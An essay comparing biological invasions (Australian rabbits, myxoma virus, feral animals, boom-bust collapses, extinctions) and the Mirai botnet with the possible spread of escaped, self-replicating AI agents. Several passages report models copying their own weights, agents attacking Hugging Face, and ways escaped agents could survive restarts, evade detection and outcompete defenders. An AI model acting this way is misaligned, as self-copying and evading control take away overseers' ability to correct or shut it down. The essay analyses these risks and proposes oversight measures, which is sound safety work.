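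The marbled crayfish managed without any of this. Every one is a female that produces copies of herself from unfertilised eggs. German aquarium owners had the species by 1995, and releases followed. Gutekunst and colleagues (2018) found almost no genetic differences among crayfish from different countries, yet the species' range in Madagascar had grown about a hundredfold in ten years. An invader can therefore spread a long way without adapting, if the form that people release already suits the new place. A population of identical AI agents could do the same. (Like any monoculture, it would also share every weakness.)

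### Rabbits that spread and rabbits that didn't

The first British fleet to settle Australia brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788. Over the next seven decades, people imported more than 90 further shipments of rabbits and released at least 30% of those shipments into the wild. Most of the rabbits were domestic, tame animals with fancy coats and floppy ears. Some formed local populations, but none spread across the country.

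Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, asked relatives in England for rabbits to hunt. They had trouble finding wild ones. According to a family account, they took six half-grown rabbits from nests and added seven grey ones that villagers kept in hutches. The 13 apparently bred during the 80-day voyage, because 24 arrived on Christmas Day 1859. By 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000 on his estate. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and in 50 years covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

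*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) tested this story with DNA from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 formed one genetic group, although they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. They had both wild and domestic ancestry, and their wild relatives clustered in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the rabbits. Four rabbits from Sydney were mostly domestic. The whole mainland sample descended through the maternal line from about five introduced animals, yet its genetic diversity was only 12.3% lower than in Britain.

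Alves and colleagues think this release succeeded where so many had failed because the rabbits had wild ancestry. Farmers had been creating pasture and killing predators, which must have helped, but if that had been the only cause, several of the older populations should have expanded too. Tame rabbits with conspicuous coats are easy prey, and feral domestic rabbits do well mostly on islands with few predators and competitors. Domestic rabbits had also lived in Tasmania and New Zealand for decades without becoming serious pests, but rabbit numbers exploded there in the 1860s, around the time that stock with wild ancestry arrived.

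The origin of the invasion is now fairly well established, but its cause is less certain. Nobody released wild and domestic rabbits side by side to compare them, and pastures were expanding at the same time. One rabbit from near Sydney had almost entirely wild British ancestry, but its population hadn't spread either, though that population may have arrived after Austin's rabbits had taken the surrounding land.

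### Myxoma virus

Australia's best-known attempt to eradicate its rabbits used the myxoma virus, which causes only mild disease in its South American hosts. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* recounts that the first field releases failed in dry country without mosquitoes to carry the virus. A later release succeeded, and from December 1950 the virus spread through the south-east, killing over 99% of the rabbits it infected and reducing the rabbit population there by more than 90%.

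Within two years, both the virus and the rabbits had begun to change. Milder strains of the virus became common because infected rabbits lived longer, giving mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on. The surviving rabbits had offspring that were harder for the virus to kill.

Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, put 45 years of this change on one scale. They used old experiments in which researchers had infected wild-caught rabbits with a standard strain and counted the deaths. On their scale, the strain first released would kill about 99.97% of rabbits with no history of the disease. In 1961 it killed 71% of a group from Victoria. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, hardly changed for the next ten to fifteen, then climbed again once European rabbit fleas, which people had introduced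 to spread the virus, became established. (Researchers switched to deadlier strains as resistance grew, which could distort the scale, but rabbit counts rose and fell at about the times it implies.)

*COVID‐19, varying genetic resistance to viral disease and immune tolerance checkpoints* describes DNA evidence that the rabbits' resistance came from variants of immune genes they already had, rather than from new mutations. Even a population with about five founding mothers carried enough of these variants for resistance to evolve.

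*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* tested strains collected between 2012 and 2015, and all of them could still kill laboratory rabbits quickly. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus escaped from an island test site in 1995 and at first cut rabbit numbers by over 90%. According to *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data*, the average reduction was later 67% in drier areas and 28% in wetter ones.

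### Control that leaves survivors

If a control method kills some kinds of individual more readily than others, and the survivors breed, the kinds that are harder to kill will become more common. Suppose one rabbit in 10,000 is resistant to a disease, and each outbreak kills 90% of ordinary rabbits but only 50% of resistant ones. If offspring inherit their parents' level of resistance, the ratio of resistant to ordinary rabbits grows fivefold with each outbreak, and resistant rabbits are in the majority after six.

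Selection is much weaker if many individuals never encounter the control. If 60% of the rabbits avoid infection, 64% of ordinary rabbits and 80% of resistant ones survive each outbreak. The ratio of resistant to ordinary rabbits then grows by a quarter per outbreak, and resistant rabbits need 42 outbreaks to become the majority. A deadlier virus would slow the spread of resistance further. If it killed 99% of the ordinary rabbits it infected and 90% of the resistant ones, the ratio would grow by 6% per outbreak, because nearly all the parents of the next generation would be rabbits that had never caught it. This may be why resistance developed more slowly in Britain, where fleas spread the virus from the start and mortality was very high.

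So incomplete control doesn't produce resistance at any fixed rate, and it doesn't always favour the most troublesome individuals, as Africanised honeybees show. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African queens to Brazil to breed bees better suited to the tropics. Swarms escaped the next year, bred with the European honeybees already there and reached Texas by 1990, with a reputation for attacking people in large numbers. They reached Puerto Rico in about 1994. Within about a dozen years, the bees there were roughly as gentle as European ones, although they kept much of their African ancestry. Avalos and colleagues (2017) found signs of recent selection in their genomes. The bees probably became gentler partly because people on the crowded island destroyed colonies that attacked them and overlooked the quiet ones, but nobody has measured how much this contributed.

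### Why feral animals don't turn back into wild ones

A feral population descends from domesticated animals but breeds without human control. Even after natural selection replaces selective breeding, the population usually recovers only some of its wild ancestors' traits.

Domestic pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same size. In 1974 Dieter Kruska and Manfred Röhrs reported that pigs in the Galápagos, feral for many generations, still had small brains. Feral pigs also tend to have larger litters than wild boar, a domestic trait that helps them multiply. Some apparent reversion happens without evolution. For example, a boar's tusks grow long once nobody cuts them.

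Many feral pigs got their wild traits from wild boar. Smyser and colleagues (2020) examined the DNA of 6,566 feral pigs in the United States and found that the vast majority had both domestic and wild boar ancestry. People had released far more domestic pigs than boar, so the boar's genes seem to have done unusually well. The rabbits' history is similar, and so is the honeybees', since the European bees that beekeepers had kept in Brazil for generations never spread this way.

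The chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai also have mixed ancestry. Polynesian settlers brought birds closely related to the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, and farm chickens later joined them, many reportedly after hurricanes in 1982 and 1992 wrecked their coops. Johnsson and colleagues (2016) looked for parts of the genome where selection had recently acted in the feral birds. Most were not the parts that domestication had changed, so the birds were adapting to Kauai without simply undoing domestication. Several of the parts under selection affected reproduction, including the urge to sit on eggs.

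Feral animals may not regain their wild ancestors' traits, for several reasons. Breeding may have eliminated the ancestral gene variants, which selection can't restore. The new habitat also differs from the ancestral one (Kauai, for instance, has no established mongooses to eat the chickens), so the old traits might not help. And selection won't remove a domestic trait that does no harm in the wild.

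An escaped AI agent would likewise start with the habits its developers had trained into it. It would have no wild ancestor to revert to or breed with. The nearest counterpart might be malware, which people have spent decades improving to get past defenders, and an agent could copy its methods.

### The argument over evolvable AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape AI systems and make them dangerous. His argument relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems vary, companies keep some and drop others, and new systems copy features of old ones. Since natural selection usually favours selfish traits, Hendrycks expected the AIs that spread most widely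 to be selfish. "Selfish" here needn't imply a motive; *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to an AI that helps people build systems they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that dogs meet the same three conditions. They argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that what matters is who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs docile by killing the aggressive ones or not breeding from them, and AI companies similarly retrain or withdraw models that misbehave. A domesticated AI's traits depend on what people want, but it isn't necessarily safe, since people can breed fighting dogs and build weapons. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger.

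Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in their April 2026 PNAS paper. They separate breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AIs compete in an open environment and control erodes. They write that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably evolve in ecosystem scenarios, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites soon appeared in Tierra, a 1990s computer simulation in which short programs competed for memory and processing time.

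But they find domestication less reassuring. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers selected animals for traits that had little to do with escaping control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which is relevant to escaping control. They also warn that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to evade it. Their main recommendation is complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction.

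### Whether breeders can stay in control

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. Chess programs have become far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, depends on coding tests that people chose. Many users modify open-weight models in their own ways, but Boudry thinks these models still have breeders, just as most dogs and crops have had many breeders.

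The chess example is weak, because skill at chess doesn't help an AI get out of a computer. Training an AI to write better code also makes it better at breaking into computers, whereas breeding a cow for more milk doesn't make it better at opening gates. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had such skills because OpenAI wanted capable programmers. Boudry is right, though, that these agents weren't feral, because OpenAI still decided whether they ran and which models would succeed them.

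Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even careful breeding can fail, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, and that current systems can already replicate. As evidence they cite what they call unauthorised self-copying in the Palisade experiment, but the experimenters had told those agents to copy themselves, so the experiment doesn't show domestication breaking down.

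In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genes. That is true, but a dog can't tell which of its actions the breeder is scoring. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model to show how breeding can go wrong without deception. Their agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test measures slightly the wrong thing, trying more variants only takes the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, while their scores keep improving.

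The two sides also disagree about how much precaution uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, and gives nuclear power as an example. But Boudry supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they disagree less in practice than their titles suggest, mostly about how close such agents are. Evidence about animals can't settle that question. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks takes an intermediate view in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). Brooks finds the biological analysis sound but doesn't think current trends show that AI is becoming a new form of life.

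### What would happen to feral AI

Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and accepts that trying to destroy it would breed hardier strains. But Boudry predicts an arms race that neither side wins permanently, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and docile AIs could hunt the feral ones.

Rabbits and myxoma virus partly fit this prediction. Neither has eliminated the other in over 70 years. But Cooke and colleagues point out that an advance on one side didn't always provoke a counter-advance on the other, as it would in a strict arms race. Resistance stalled for a decade or more, while many young rabbits recovered from the disease and then starved. The virus also killed more than 90% of the rabbits at the start, so an arms race can do enormous damage before it reaches a stalemate.

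The other precedents are less comforting than Boudry suggests. Parasites and hosts that have long lived together are the pairs that survived, while an introduced enemy may meet victims with no defences, as the brown tree snake did on Guam. Computer viruses are also a poor guide because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, most copy themselves without mutating. Human programmers have made nearly all the improvements, so the record shows how defenders cope with human attackers but little about how they would cope with malware that evolves on its own.

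Boudry also thinks that drives for self-preservation and dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to appear, unless somebody programmed them in. Animals can change much faster. Rabbits gained substantial resistance in ten years, and the beetles changed in ten generations. But in those cases selection increased traits that some individuals already had, whereas Boudry is talking about entirely new drives. So how quickly AI agents could evolve such drives depends partly on what they are like before release. In tests, some models have copied their own weights without being told to. If that tendency varied among escaped agents and their copies kept it, selection could strengthen it fairly quickly.

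As with the crayfish, selection cannot favor one copy over another if they are identical. Differences would have to come from the agents' notes, tools and instructions, from retraining, or from a switch to another model. Agents can also make such changes on purpose. Boudry and Friederich point out that evolution would no longer be blind if intelligent agents planned their own, but it might not be any safer.

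Australia's rabbits are the most relevant case for domestic habits. Domestic stock failed to take over the continent for 70 years, which supports the view that breeding for human purposes leaves animals poorly equipped for life in the wild. Then a single small shipment of rabbits with different ancestry succeeded. Similarly, if AI companies' models all proved very bad at surviving on their own, that would be little evidence about a model someone had deliberately trained to survive.

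### Measuring whether AI can evolve

Neither side says how anyone would recognise the move from breeding to open evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask whether each system can "become a lineage". Regulators would check whether the system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether it has ways of producing variants, whether anything favours some variants over others, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Developers would have to record the descent of each part that can change, stop agents from buying computing power or deploying themselves without supervision, and test in advance that shutdown works.

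The checklist is useful because a system with four of the properties may be harmless until an update adds the fifth. But despite the title, it contains no numerical thresholds. Nearly every agent with a memory has some persistence and some variation, so regulators would need to know how much of each is dangerous. The reproduction number, R, is an obvious candidate for a threshold. If R stays below 1 under realistic defences, a lineage should die out before it evolves much, though a variant that appears in the meantime could push R above 1.

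Investigators could also use records of descent to test directly for selection, much as researchers tested rabbits with a standard strain of virus. They could save agents found before a clean-up and agents that survived it, then run the same detection software on both groups in a closed network. If the software caught fewer of the survivors, and the copies they made were equally hard to catch, the clean-up would have selected for evasion.

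## Population booms, collapses and long-term decline

Some invasive species multiply until they seem unstoppable and then almost disappear, apparently without human intervention. Ecologists call this pattern boom and bust. Canadian waterweed reached Britain in the 1840s, choked canals and rivers within a few years, and later dwindled in one waterway after another for unknown reasons. If most invasions ended this way, doing nothing might often be sensible.

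### How far, how fast and for how long

How common busts are depends partly on how a bust is defined, and many researchers don't define it. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 56 papers on the subject. In 23 of them, the only evidence of a bust was a verbal description, and three gave no criterion. In the papers that reported the size of the fall, it ranged from about 50% to more than 98% of the population.

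A measurable definition needs three numbers. For example, a population has collapsed if

N ≤ (1 − f) × N_peak, starting within T years of the peak and lasting at least D years

where N_peak is the highest population size and f is the share lost. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, looked for falls of at least 90% in less than 30 years. A stricter version allows ten years for the same fall and requires numbers to stay low for three. A population that shrank steadily from 10,000 to 900 over 20 years would meet the first standard and fail the second. No single standard suits every species, because ten years is many generations for a water flea and less than one for most trees.

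Simberloff and Gibbons concluded that spontaneous crashes are a minor phenomenon. Only a few species had collapsed repeatedly, and competitors that people introduced later probably caused several of the crashes that looked spontaneous. Other ecologists think busts are common, and some later work on introduced birds found many severe collapses. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, say that how often busts happen is still little known because good data are scarce.

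Few records are long enough to show how introduced populations change over the long term. In *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) searched 1,816 sets of counts of invertebrates in European rivers and streams. Only 165 followed an introduced species for at least five years in a row, and only 57 for ten. Trends differed markedly even between populations of the same species. In *Long-term trends in abundances of non-native species*, Haubrock, Pilotto and colleagues also found that trends across a wider range of European species depended on context, including temperature and rainfall.

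The New Zealand mud snail is unusually well recorded. At 59% of 306 European sites, the running total of snails rose steeply and then levelled off because later samples contained few snails. But the snail's abundance generally increased between 1979 and 2020, so local collapses don't imply that a species is declining overall.

A bust may also be temporary. *Asynchronous declines of native and exotic insect predators reduce pest suppression potential* analyses 31 years of ladybird counts at a Michigan research station, where introduced species peaked in 2005 and again in 2023. Anyone who stopped counting between those years might have reported a bust. Some booms last. According to *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*, an introduced water flea has been abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s.

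### Why records exaggerate busts

Researchers usually measure a bust by comparing the highest count with the lowest one after it. Suppose a population has no trend and its yearly counts vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300. Over 30 years, the highest count will typically be about 1,600 and the lowest about 400. If the lowest comes later, the population will seem to have lost 75% of its members. In simulated data, Strayer and colleagues found that this method often detected busts in populations that had none, especially when the counts were noisy.

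Choosing which populations to study adds another bias, because dramatic booms attract attention. Suppose 100 populations all fluctuate like this one, and ecologists start monitoring the ten with the highest counts this year. Those ten average about 1,500. If each year's fluctuation is independent of the last, they will average about 1,000 next year, so the study will record a fall of about a third in its first year.

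A comparison of averages is less misleading:

B = (average of earlier years − average of later years) / average of earlier years

B is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the population has died out. For the population with no trend, B would usually be close to 0, but the bias comes back if researchers choose the highest count as the first year. Strayer and colleagues had better results with a statistical test for sudden shifts, which gave few false alarms in their simulations. But the test typically didn't detect a bust that began in year 10 until about year 14 or 15.

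### What makes populations collapse

Only 16 of the 56 papers demonstrated a cause, while 35 merely suggested one. Deliberate control was the most frequently demonstrated cause, but suppressing a population does not show whether it would have collapsed by itself.

The reindeer on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea are a well-documented case of a population collapsing after exhausting its food. The US Coast Guard released 29 of them there in 1944. The island had no predators and thick mats of lichen for the reindeer to eat, and by the summer of 1963 the herd had grown to about 6,000. Nearly all of them died the following winter, and in 1966 the biologist David Klein counted 42. Klein had found that adult reindeer weighed about 40% less in 1963 than in 1957, so the herd was already short of food before the crash. The winter was exceptionally harsh, which probably explains why the crash came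 that year.

A population can overshoot like this if it grows fast and responds late to crowding. One simple model gives the next generation's size as

N × e^(r(1 − N/K))

where K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate per generation. Suppose K is 1,000 and the population starts at 500. With r = 0.5, it grows to 642, then 768, and settles near 1,000. With r = 3, it jumps to 2,241, crashes to 54 and recovers to about 925. That is a 98% collapse without a new enemy or any change in the environment.

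An invader can also make its habitat worse for itself. Strayer and colleagues describe smooth cordgrass in China's Yangtze estuary, which grew for about five years and then declined. The grass had trapped so much sediment that the tide flooded it for less time, and dead stems had piled up. The evidence covers 16 years, but it comes from comparing patches of different ages (a chronosequence) rather than following one patch over time, so other differences between the patches could explain part of the pattern.

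An invasive species that left its old enemies behind may later face enemies in its new range. A 2022 field study by LeBrun and colleagues comes close to the best evidence of this I could ask for. It examined the tawny crazy ant, a South American species that has invaded the southern United States.

 LeBrun and colleagues followed 15 populations for several years. Every population with a particular fungus-like parasite declined, and 62% of those populations disappeared. The researchers then put infected ants among healthy ones in a Texas state park, and that population disappeared too. Without this experiment, the parasite might simply have been spreading in populations that were already failing. (Myxoma virus also caused a collapse among Australia's rabbits, though a partial and temporary one.)

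Busts caused by natives adapting to an invader are harder to find, though natives can reduce an invader's impact without reducing its numbers. Zebra mussels, which come from eastern Europe, invaded New York's Hudson River in the early 1990s. Over the next 20 years, their yearly mortality rose from 46% to more than 99%, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled to replace the dead. But the mussels became smaller, and populations of tiny drifting animals, which had declined after the invasion, recovered.

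In many lakes, zebra mussels have boomed and then declined within a few years of the arrival of a later invader, the quagga mussel. Quaggas spread more slowly but usually win where the two meet. Laboratory work by Stoeckmann (2003) suggests that they win because they use less energy to stay alive and have more left for growth. The zebra mussels' decline did not help native species, because across much of the Great Lakes the replacement greatly increased the total number of mussels and their effects.

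The clearest case of inbreeding is the wolf population of Isle Royale, in Lake Superior, which people didn't introduce. A few wolves crossed the ice to the island in the late 1940s. Their descendants fell from 24 in 2009 to two in 2016, although moose, their main prey, were plentiful. The last two were father and daughter as well as half-siblings. Genome studies found severe inbreeding, and many of the wolves had deformed spines. Accidents also contributed to the decline, including the drowning of three wolves in an old mine shaft. Inbreeding doesn't always stop an invader, however. Marbled crayfish have spread despite being genetically identical.

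### Why waiting is a poor policy

The collapse of an invasive population can't bring back a species that the invader has wiped out, and other damage may last for decades. On St. Matthew Island, lichens had regained only a small part of their former abundance 40 years after the reindeer died. In Iceland, the introduced Nootka lupin enriches the soil with nitrogen. It may then give way to cow parsley, an introduced plant that needs rich soil, rather than to the original vegetation. Yet Strayer and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

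Early observations can also be falsely reassuring. *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities* (Soto 2024) found that invasions of European fresh waters often had benign effects on native invertebrates for about five years, but mostly negative effects after that. A manager who waited to see whether an invader was harmful could easily lose those five years of time to act. Waiting makes most sense for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly elsewhere, and even they may do lasting damage before they collapse.

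### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords. Its controllers used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked Mirai for seven months by recording its attempts to contact 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

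| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 20 hours | About 65,000 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | About 100,000 |

The number of infected devices fell by 83% in three months, which is short of Simberloff and Gibbons's 90%. Measured from the 300,000 of September, before the brief peak, the decline was only 67%.

Patching probably ended Mirai's November peak. A new version had begun to exploit a flaw in home routers, including those of Deutsche Telekom's customers, and the company soon issued a fix. Infections in several European networks rose and fell within about two weeks.

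The longer decline was uneven across networks. Between September and February, Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its infected devices, and two other operators' networks lost 80% and 90%. Together these three accounted for 30% of the total losses, while a few other networks gained infections. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that certain operators had acted against Mirai, which is plausible, but they had no direct record of what the operators did.

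Competition broke up the original botnet. Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, and rivals soon launched their own versions. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and by mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original. Changing quickly didn't guarantee success. One version that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of the 33 by a rough measure of size, while the largest showed no sign of change.

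Mirai also disappeared from a device whenever the device restarted. The security consultant Ken Munro told The Register that this kept individual botnets small, because rivals raced to recapture each device (*Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?*, 2017).

*Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) used 7,500 decoy devices to track botnet infections in early 2018. On an average day, the various versions of the malware infected about 27,200 devices and lost about 26,800. The reproduction number, R, was 1.0033, so each infection barely replaced itself. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that had been infected before. One botnet grew from 810 devices to 3,455 in Vietnam in a single day after its operator added the factory password of an old video recorder.

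Even an R of 1.0033 may overstate how well Mirai sustained itself. Griffioen concluded in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that Mirai and its variants would die out if people didn't keep restarting them. The measured R presumably includes infections that resulted from those restarts. If so, Mirai would resemble the island population that looked established but depended on 50 new arrivals a year.

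People kept launching new versions of Mirai after the original botnet collapsed. Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but anyone could still use the code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examines four later versions, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes unrelated criminals still running Mirai's descendants about a decade after the first outbreak.

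### Would AI agents decline in the same way?

Patching could cause a similar fall in a population of AI agents that relied on one flaw. But a patch only keeps out new intruders. Unlike Mirai, an agent that had saved its weights and a startup program to disk could survive a restart. Agents might also find another flaw without waiting for a human programmer to write code that exploits it.

A takedown could work well against agents that all depended on one company's hosted model. If the agents ran on copies of an open-weight model, removing a control server or arresting whoever released them might achieve little, because anyone could start again with the same files, as Mirai's imitators did.

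Competition for machines could shrink one group of agents without shrinking the total. Griffioen found that each version of the Mirai malware mostly recaptured its own devices after a restart, and that any version that grew did so largely by taking devices from the others. Quagga mussels became more numerous than the zebra mussels they replaced. A more capable group of agents might displace a weaker one and then spread to machines that the weaker group couldn't use. Competition would help defenders only if it left machines unoccupied for long enough to secure them.

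Agents might overshoot as the reindeer did, because defenders respond late. A population that doubled every three days would grow tenfold in 10 days, the median time that companies take to notice an intrusion. It could therefore be large when owners began to remove it, and then fall steeply. But computing power isn't used up as lichen is. Any surviving agents could return to the cleaned machines unless somebody had also fixed the weakness that let them in. Inbreeding has no close counterpart, because an exact copy of a program works as well as the original.

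To find out why the number of agents had fallen, investigators could compare patched networks with similar unpatched ones. They could also count all strains together, so that one strain replacing another didn't look like a decline. They would also need to check whether people were still releasing new agents.

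## Extinctions and the dispute over how much harm invaders do

An invader can wipe out other species even if its own population later collapses. The main worldwide evidence on extinctions caused by invaders is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, in which experts judge how close each species is to extinction and list the causes of its decline. Estimates of invaders' share of extinctions vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things.

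### What the extinction records show

*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 30 invasive mammal predators, including cats, rats and foxes, contributed to 58% of recent bird, mammal and reptile extinctions. The researchers' article for a general audience in The Conversation, *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, breaks this down into 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles. Feral cats contributed to 63 of these extinctions. The predators also threaten 596 surviving species.

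Other counts include introduced species of every kind. Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016) ranked them second among the causes of extinction since 1500 in plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions* (Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, 2019) used newer data that also covered invertebrates, and ranked introduced species first, ahead of hunting and harvesting. The broadest review is *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity.

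| Source | Extinctions covered | Introduced species contributed | Introduced species were the only listed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi | All 935 plants and animals | 300 (32%) | 126 (13%) |
| Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi | The 474 with any listed cause | 300 (63%) | 126 (27%) |
| Roy and colleagues | Recorded plants and animals | 60% | 16% |

The first two rows use the same data. Experts listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species, and leaving these out doubles the share blamed on introduced species. The higher share applies to all 935 only if introduced species were to blame for the unexplained extinctions as often as for the others. They may have been to blame less often, since a cat eating birds is easier to notice than a slow change in the soil.

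One predator, the rosy wolfsnail, may account for nearly half of the 300 extinctions. People took it to islands across the South Pacific to control the giant African land snail, but the wolfsnail ate the native snails. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi report that it was probably directly responsible for at least 134 extinctions.

In 174 of the 300 cases, something else contributed too, most often hunting or farming. Suppose a bird population has 0.5 births and 0.4 deaths per bird per year. Rats add 0.08 deaths per bird per year, and forest clearance adds another 0.08. The population's growth rate is 0.02 with either threat alone but −0.06 with both, so the bird dies out. Either removing the rats or sparing the forest would have saved it, so both are causes. So if introduced species contributed to 60% of extinctions, other threats could have contributed to far more than the remaining 40%.

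### Why predators eliminate more species than competitors

*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* covers 152 bird species and subspecies that invaders helped to eliminate. Predation contributed to 117 of these extinctions, habitat damage to 31, disease to 29 and competition to only six, with some birds facing more than one of these. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, which also considers fish, molluscs and insects, likewise concludes that predators are far more likely than competitors to cause extinctions. Yet Roy and colleagues attribute more of the reported harm to native species to competition (24%) than to predation (18%).

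A simple model suggests why. Let N be the number of natives, K their carrying capacity and r their growth rate. If an introduced predator kills them at a constant rate m, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN

The native population settles at K(1 − m/r), where K is its size without the predator, r is its maximum growth rate per individual, and m is the rate at which the predator kills each individual. If m is greater than r, the natives die out. With r = 0.5, a killing rate of 0.3 leaves 40% of them and a rate of 0.6 leaves none. The model assumes that each native's risk of being killed stays the same as natives become rare. This is realistic if the predator lives mainly on other prey, as the brown tree snake could live on Guam's lizards.

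For an introduced competitor, the equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + αC)/K)

Here C is the number of competitors, and α is the effect of one competitor on the natives' resources, relative to that of one native. Natives that have become rare can recover if αC is less than K. Suppose the place has room for 1,000 of either plant and α is 0.6, because the two plants' needs only partly overlap. Even 1,000 competitors take only 600 of the natives' 1,000 places, so the natives survive in smaller numbers. If α is above 1, the natives die out there, but they may persist in drier or colder places where the competitor does badly.

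Prey can survive where a predator can't reach them, so the ecologist Dov Sax overstated the case when he told The New York Times in 2008, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." But a small island or a lake has few such refuges. According to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*, islands make up 5.3% of the world's land and account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500. Islands have therefore had over 50 times as many of these extinctions per square kilometre as the continents, though they also have more species that live nowhere else. Many island animals are also naive about predators.

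Lakes can be equally isolated. People introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, to Lake Victoria in 1954, and it ate many of the native fish, although fishing and pollution also harmed them.

An introduced disease can eliminate a species in much the same way if it has another host. A disease that infected only one rare bird would spread less easily as that bird became rarer. But avian malaria in Hawaii also infects introduced birds that tolerate it better, so mosquitoes can keep carrying it to the last vulnerable native birds.

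### Whether competing plants will cause extinctions later

New Zealand has about 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild, roughly as many as it has natives, but by 2008 botanists had recorded only three extinctions of native plants. Sax and Steven Gaines used island records like these to argue that competition from introduced species rarely causes extinctions. They found that the number of introduced plant species had grown steadily with no sign that the islands were full, which suggested that newcomers could establish without natives dying out.

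The other possibility is that the extinctions are still to come. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for future losses that will result from changes that have already happened. Suppose a native plant can grow in 1,000 meadows. Each year it dies out in 2% of the meadows it occupies, and each population would start an average of 0.05 new ones a year if every other meadow were empty and suitable. Losses and gains balance when it occupies 600 meadows. An invasive grass then takes over 700 meadows at random, leaving the plant in 180 of the other 300. Each population can now start at most 0.015 new ones a year, which is too few to replace the 2% that die out. The plant will eventually disappear, but in this model it still occupies about 64 meadows after 100 years, 31 after 200 and six after 500.

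Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, studied invasive grasses and concluded that most plant invasions are too recent for us to see their full effect. In their study, the extinction debt (the extinctions expected to follow after a delay) arose because the native plants' refuges shrank and fewer seeds travelled between them.

Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that introduced plants haven't been wholly responsible for any known plant extinction. But they think ecologists should look for earlier signs of decline. They describe six thresholds:

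1. Deaths exceed births and arrivals, so a population shrinks.
2. No living plants remain at a site, though seeds survive in the soil.
3. The seeds at that site are gone too.
4. No living plants remain at any site, but some seeds survive.
5. The species survives only in cultivation or seed stores.
6. Nothing survives.

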